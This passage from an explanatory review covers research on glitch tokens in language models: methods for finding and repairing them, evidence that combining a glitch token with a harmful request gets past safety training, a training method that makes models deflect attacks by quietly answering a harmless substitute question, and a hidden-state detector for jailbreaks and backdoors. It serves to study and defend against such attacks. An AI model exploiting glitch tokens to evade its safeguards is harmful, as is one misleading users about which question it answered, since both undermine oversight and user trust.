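This comparison is probably unfair to GlitchHunter, which doesn't rank tokens. It begins with random samples from every cluster, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first round alone takes about 1,600 tests. Its first 1,000 candidates are therefore weak evidence of what it would find by the end. The result does show that GlitchHunter is a poor choice for someone who can run only a few tests. Land and Bartolo's much simpler method came close to GlitchMiner and beat it on some models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 1,000 candidates.

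Wu and colleagues did not directly compare GlitchMiner with GlitchProber because GlitchProber needs labeled examples to train its classifier. That is a weak reason, since they could have counted the tests used for labeling toward the 1,000.

### Later repair methods

Fan and colleagues judged GlitchProber's repair rate of about 50% to be "still a long way from being usable". They agreed that the MLP values in the later layers were the right place to intervene, but objected to picking neurons by a threshold. A badly chosen threshold could affect healthy neurons, they argued, and different glitch tokens may need different corrections. GlitchCleaner instead adds small trainable parts to the MLPs, less than 0.1% of the model's size, and trains them on glitch tokens paired with the right answers. These parts switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token, so the original model processes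 all other inputs.

Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88%. Their training examples use the same repetition prompt they used to identify glitch tokens, so the rate may partly reflect training on the test task.

GlitchPatch changes how text is split into tokens and leaves the model unchanged. One of its examples is "fortawesome", the name behind a library of icons. When the name is a single token, the model describes a game about building forts. Adding a space in the middle splits the name into two normal tokens, and the model describes the icons correctly. GlitchPatch also replaces the faulty token with normal ones, but it does so without changing the text.

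Deleting the tokenizer's rule for building a glitch token is the obvious repair, but it damages other words. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without that token, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and the model fails on it. Deleting the rules for all of this model's glitch tokens repaired 41% of them but broke 6% of its normal tokens. Because normal tokens are far more common, the total number of glitch tokens went up.

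GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokenizer and replaces glitch tokens only after it has finished. For each one, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same string, tries up to eight of the most promising on the model, and gives each a score:

U = (fixed / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

GlitchPatch scores each replacement using 12 test prompts. Suppose a model passes 6 of them with the original token. A replacement that fixes 5 of the 6 failures, breaks 1 of the 6 passes and adds 2 tokens scores about 0.08, above the minimum of 0.05. If it fixed only 4, the score would be slightly negative and GlitchPatch would reject it. A replacement must also pass three basic checks and then four final ones before GlitchPatch adds it to a lookup table. When the model is in use, GlitchPatch only looks up replacements in the table.

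On ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens. In the same tests, GlitchCleaner repaired 70.73%, GlitchEdit 58.39%, and GlitchProber 24.63%. GlitchEdit, which changes the embeddings of glitch tokens, comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026). GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so it could not break any.

GlitchProber's rate was half what Zhang and colleagues had reported. The broader definition of a glitch token explains little of this gap, because the rate was 22.9% with the repetition task alone. The newer models or the settings used for the rerun are more likely causes. On practical tasks, such as answering questions about a name or completing code that contained a glitch token, GlitchProber raised average accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.8%, while GlitchPatch raised it to 67.8%.

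GlitchPatch also has limits. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B can't be split into normal tokens. The lookup table fits only one version of a model, so a developer has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors. GlitchPatch also needs a list of glitch tokens to start from. Its developers made theirs by testing every entry in all ten vocabularies, the slow search that Li and colleagues had built GlitchHunter to avoid.

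## What the work says about AI safety

### What can be known of Li's views

Li does not seem to have given interviews or published essays or policy statements in English, though there may be some in Chinese. Li's Researchr profile lists none. This section therefore relies on Li's papers, all of which have several authors. Li was willing to publish the statements in them, but may not have written them and might have worded them differently alone.

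In the glitch token study, Li and colleagues treat tokenizers as a neglected source of failure. They call the robustness of tokenization "uncharted territory", although language models depend on it. This is slightly overstated, since *GlitchPatch* cites work from 2018 and 2020 that split the same training text in different ways to help models cope better with unusual splits. But that work didn't address individual defective tokens, which had received little attention outside LessWrong.

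Li and colleagues also argue that finding glitch tokens early makes models more trustworthy. Wrong or misleading answers make users lose confidence in a model, and an attacker could exploit the same faults. They recommend more careful selection of training data, better model designs, testing after training, and updates as new glitch tokens are discovered.

The study tests none of these remedies, and the first could backfire. If the LessWrong explanation of glitch tokens is right, filtering the training text more strictly would create more of them, unless developers also filtered the text used to build the vocabulary.

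Most of this is about reliability, and the study has little evidence on safety. Li and colleagues conclude that glitch tokens can prompt toxic content, and their example is an obscene insult that Text-Davinci-003 produced in response to a string of punctuation. An insult is a much smaller problem than a model helping someone do something dangerous, which the study could not have detected because it only asked models to repeat, spell and count. Zhang and colleagues, including Li, also warn of "even harmful results" in the abstract of GlitchProber.

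### Do glitch tokens get past safety training?

The main evidence that glitch tokens can bypass safety mechanisms comes from a team that did not include Li. Tang and colleagues reported at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 that simple uses of these tokens bypass the mechanisms in many models. One of the paper's ten authors, Tianwei Zhang of NTU, had co-written "MASTERKEY" with several of Li's co-authors.

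Tang and colleagues tested models by combining a glitch token with a request that the model should refuse. On average across the models, 96.36% of these requests got an unsafe answer before the researchers repaired the tokens, and 2.87% did afterward.

The first figure is probably not typical of glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch*, which has the same two lead authors, used the same approach with 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, but drew the glitch tokens at random from all those detected. The unsafe rate before repair was only 23.4%. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93 of the 100 they checked.

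*GlitchPatch* describes this result as reproducing the earlier findings, but 23.4% is about a quarter of 96.36%. Newer models can't be the main reason for the gap, since the rate was only 30.9% even for the old Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Tang and colleagues may have used more effective tokens, or different ways of exploiting them.

The second experiment also compared four repair methods. In this table, both columns are averages over the three models.

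| Repair method | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% |

The last row is the best evidence that glitch tokens weaken refusals. *GlitchPatch* does not report how often the models gave unsafe answers to the same requests without a glitch token, so some of the 23.4% could have had other causes. But GlitchPatch changes only how a request is split into tokens, so the fall to 6.1% is hard to explain unless glitch tokens caused most of the unsafe answers.

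GlitchProber, the repair method Li co-developed, barely helped. GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but prevented far fewer unsafe answers, so the share of tokens repaired is a poor measure of safety. A model can learn to repeat a token correctly and still give an unsafe answer when the token appears in a harmful request.

Tang and colleagues also report that the risk transfers between model families and tokenizers, and that it extends to commercial products and to moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. The transfer is surprising because a string that is a single glitch token in one vocabulary may be several normal tokens in another, as if GlitchPatch had already repaired it. Li and colleagues had found that even two Llama 2 models with the same vocabulary shared only about a third of their glitch tokens. The strings that transfer may be ones that many vocabularies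 contain, or odd strings may weaken refusals for reasons unrelated to the vocabulary. In the second case, repairing tokens one at a time would not be enough.

### GlitchQuiz and GlitchEdit

Tang and colleagues developed GlitchQuiz to find glitch tokens and GlitchEdit to repair them. They say the way people learn a language inspired GlitchQuiz. It uses the three proxy tasks from Li's study, with more varied prompt wording. In the version used for *GlitchPatch*, the model must repeat a token byte for byte, spell it with the characters in the right order, and give an exact count.

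Tang and colleagues call GlitchQuiz a "red-teaming framework", meaning a way of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. But its tasks detect tokens that a model handles badly, whether or not they are dangerous. The tasks also have the same weakness as the counting task in Li's study.

GlitchEdit changes the embedding of a glitch token by mixing it with the embeddings of normal tokens nearby. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, and the glitch token were at (8, 0) and its normal neighbors averaged (2, 4), an even mix would move it to (5, 2). For the comparison in *GlitchPatch*, the researchers tried between 1 and 10 neighbors and varied the mix in steps of a tenth. They chose the settings by how the model behaved, and kept the original embedding if no edit worked.

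The edit requires no retraining because it replaces only a few rows in the model's table of embeddings and leaves its layers unchanged. It also doesn't slow the model down. On the ten models in *GlitchPatch*, preparing the edits took an average of 4.3 hours, and the edits broke only 182 normal tokens in total. One possible cause is that some models use the same table to read tokens and to choose the next one, so an edit meant for the input can also affect the output.

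GlitchEdit seems better at making a token safe than at teaching the model what the token means. When the researchers asked five models about things whose names contained a glitch token, the share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 51.4% with GlitchEdit, compared with 69.3% with GlitchPatch. This may be because a token's neighbors can be unrelated to the name it stands for.

### Disclosure

Tang and colleagues disclosed their findings to nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *GlitchPatch* cites user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens are still a problem in recent models. The GPT-6 report describes a model repeating a token endlessly, a reliability failure that provides little evidence about safety.

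Li's two 2024 preprints on safety training report that it can leave harmful content in open-weight models suppressed but recoverable, and they call for stronger safeguards. The December preprint says its findings were disclosed to the developers. Disclosure can do less for open-weight models than for a service like ChatGPT, because a company can update its own service for everyone at once but can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

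### Training a model to deflect

Some attacks on safety training interfere with how a model chooses its next token, so that it can't express a refusal. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) train models to respond to such attacks with an answer that sounds cooperative but addresses a harmless question on the same topic. Asked for ideas for stealing from a museum, for instance, the model explains how museums protect their collections.

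The researchers started with 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o turn each into a harmless question. They then paired each instruction with 34 cooperative opening phrases, which gave 3,400 training and evaluation examples. Each example contains a safe answer and a harmful one that begin with the same phrase, so the model has to learn to answer safely after it has started to sound helpful.

Training reduces the following quantity, averaged over the examples:

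L = −log σ(β log π(y⁺) − β log π(y⁻)) − λ log π(y⁺)

Here π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the model's probabilities for the safe and the harmful answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the safe answer becomes more likely than the harmful one. The second rewards a high probability for the safe answer regardless of the harmful one, which helps keep the model's writing fluent. The constant β sets the strength of the preference, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

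Rachidy and colleagues tested the result on 520 harmful requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. These are the shares of unsafe answers under attack:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 94.7% | 13.1% |

An earlier defense, which trains a model to return to refusing after a bad start, only lowered the rate for Llama-2-7B-chat to 59.4%. The training method mattered a great deal. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on the same examples with direct preference optimization, a more common method, its rate was still 72.6%.

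The training changed the models' scores on short tests of knowledge and mathematics by no more than two percentage points. The models still usually refused harmful requests made without any attack, although Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 96% to 86%.

These are good results against one attack, which the researchers put together themselves from known techniques. They did not report how the models would do against an attacker who expected deflection and tried to get around it. Deflection is also less honest than refusal, because a user with a legitimate question may not notice that the model has answered a different one, whereas after a refusal they would know to rephrase it.

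### Detecting trouble inside the model

Kailong Wang's group at HUST developed another defense, though Li is not an author. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model to make it misbehave). Like GlitchProber, it looks for signs of trouble in a model's hidden states, the numbers its layers calculate on the way to an answer. *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, a security journal, accepted the paper in March 2026.

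The method first finds the layers where normal and abnormal inputs differ most. For each layer, it averages the hidden states separately for normal and abnormal inputs and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It keeps the layers with the lowest similarity, then trains a small neural network to distinguish the two kinds of input using the hidden states in those layers. A lighter version uses only the number of active neurons in each layer.

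Zhou and colleagues report average accuracies of 97.43% for detecting jailbreaks, 91.96% for backdoors and 82.69% for hallucinations. They used the same method for all three problems but trained a separate classifier for each. They trained the jailbreak classifier on 400 normal requests and 400 attacks of four kinds, and the main test used new examples of the same four kinds. Zhou and colleagues say the classifier can also recognize new types of attack, but that test can't show how well it does so.

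Even a small false alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the fuller version of the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal requests. If a service received 100,000 requests, including 100 attacks, and the detector caught 97 of the attacks, it would also flag 999 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. A provider could reasonably use such an alarm to trigger a second check, but blocking every flagged request would annoy many innocent users.

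The detector is fast enough to run while the model is in use, and it can flag a jailbreak before the model starts to answer. But it only protects a model if the operator chooses to use the detector, and someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave it out.
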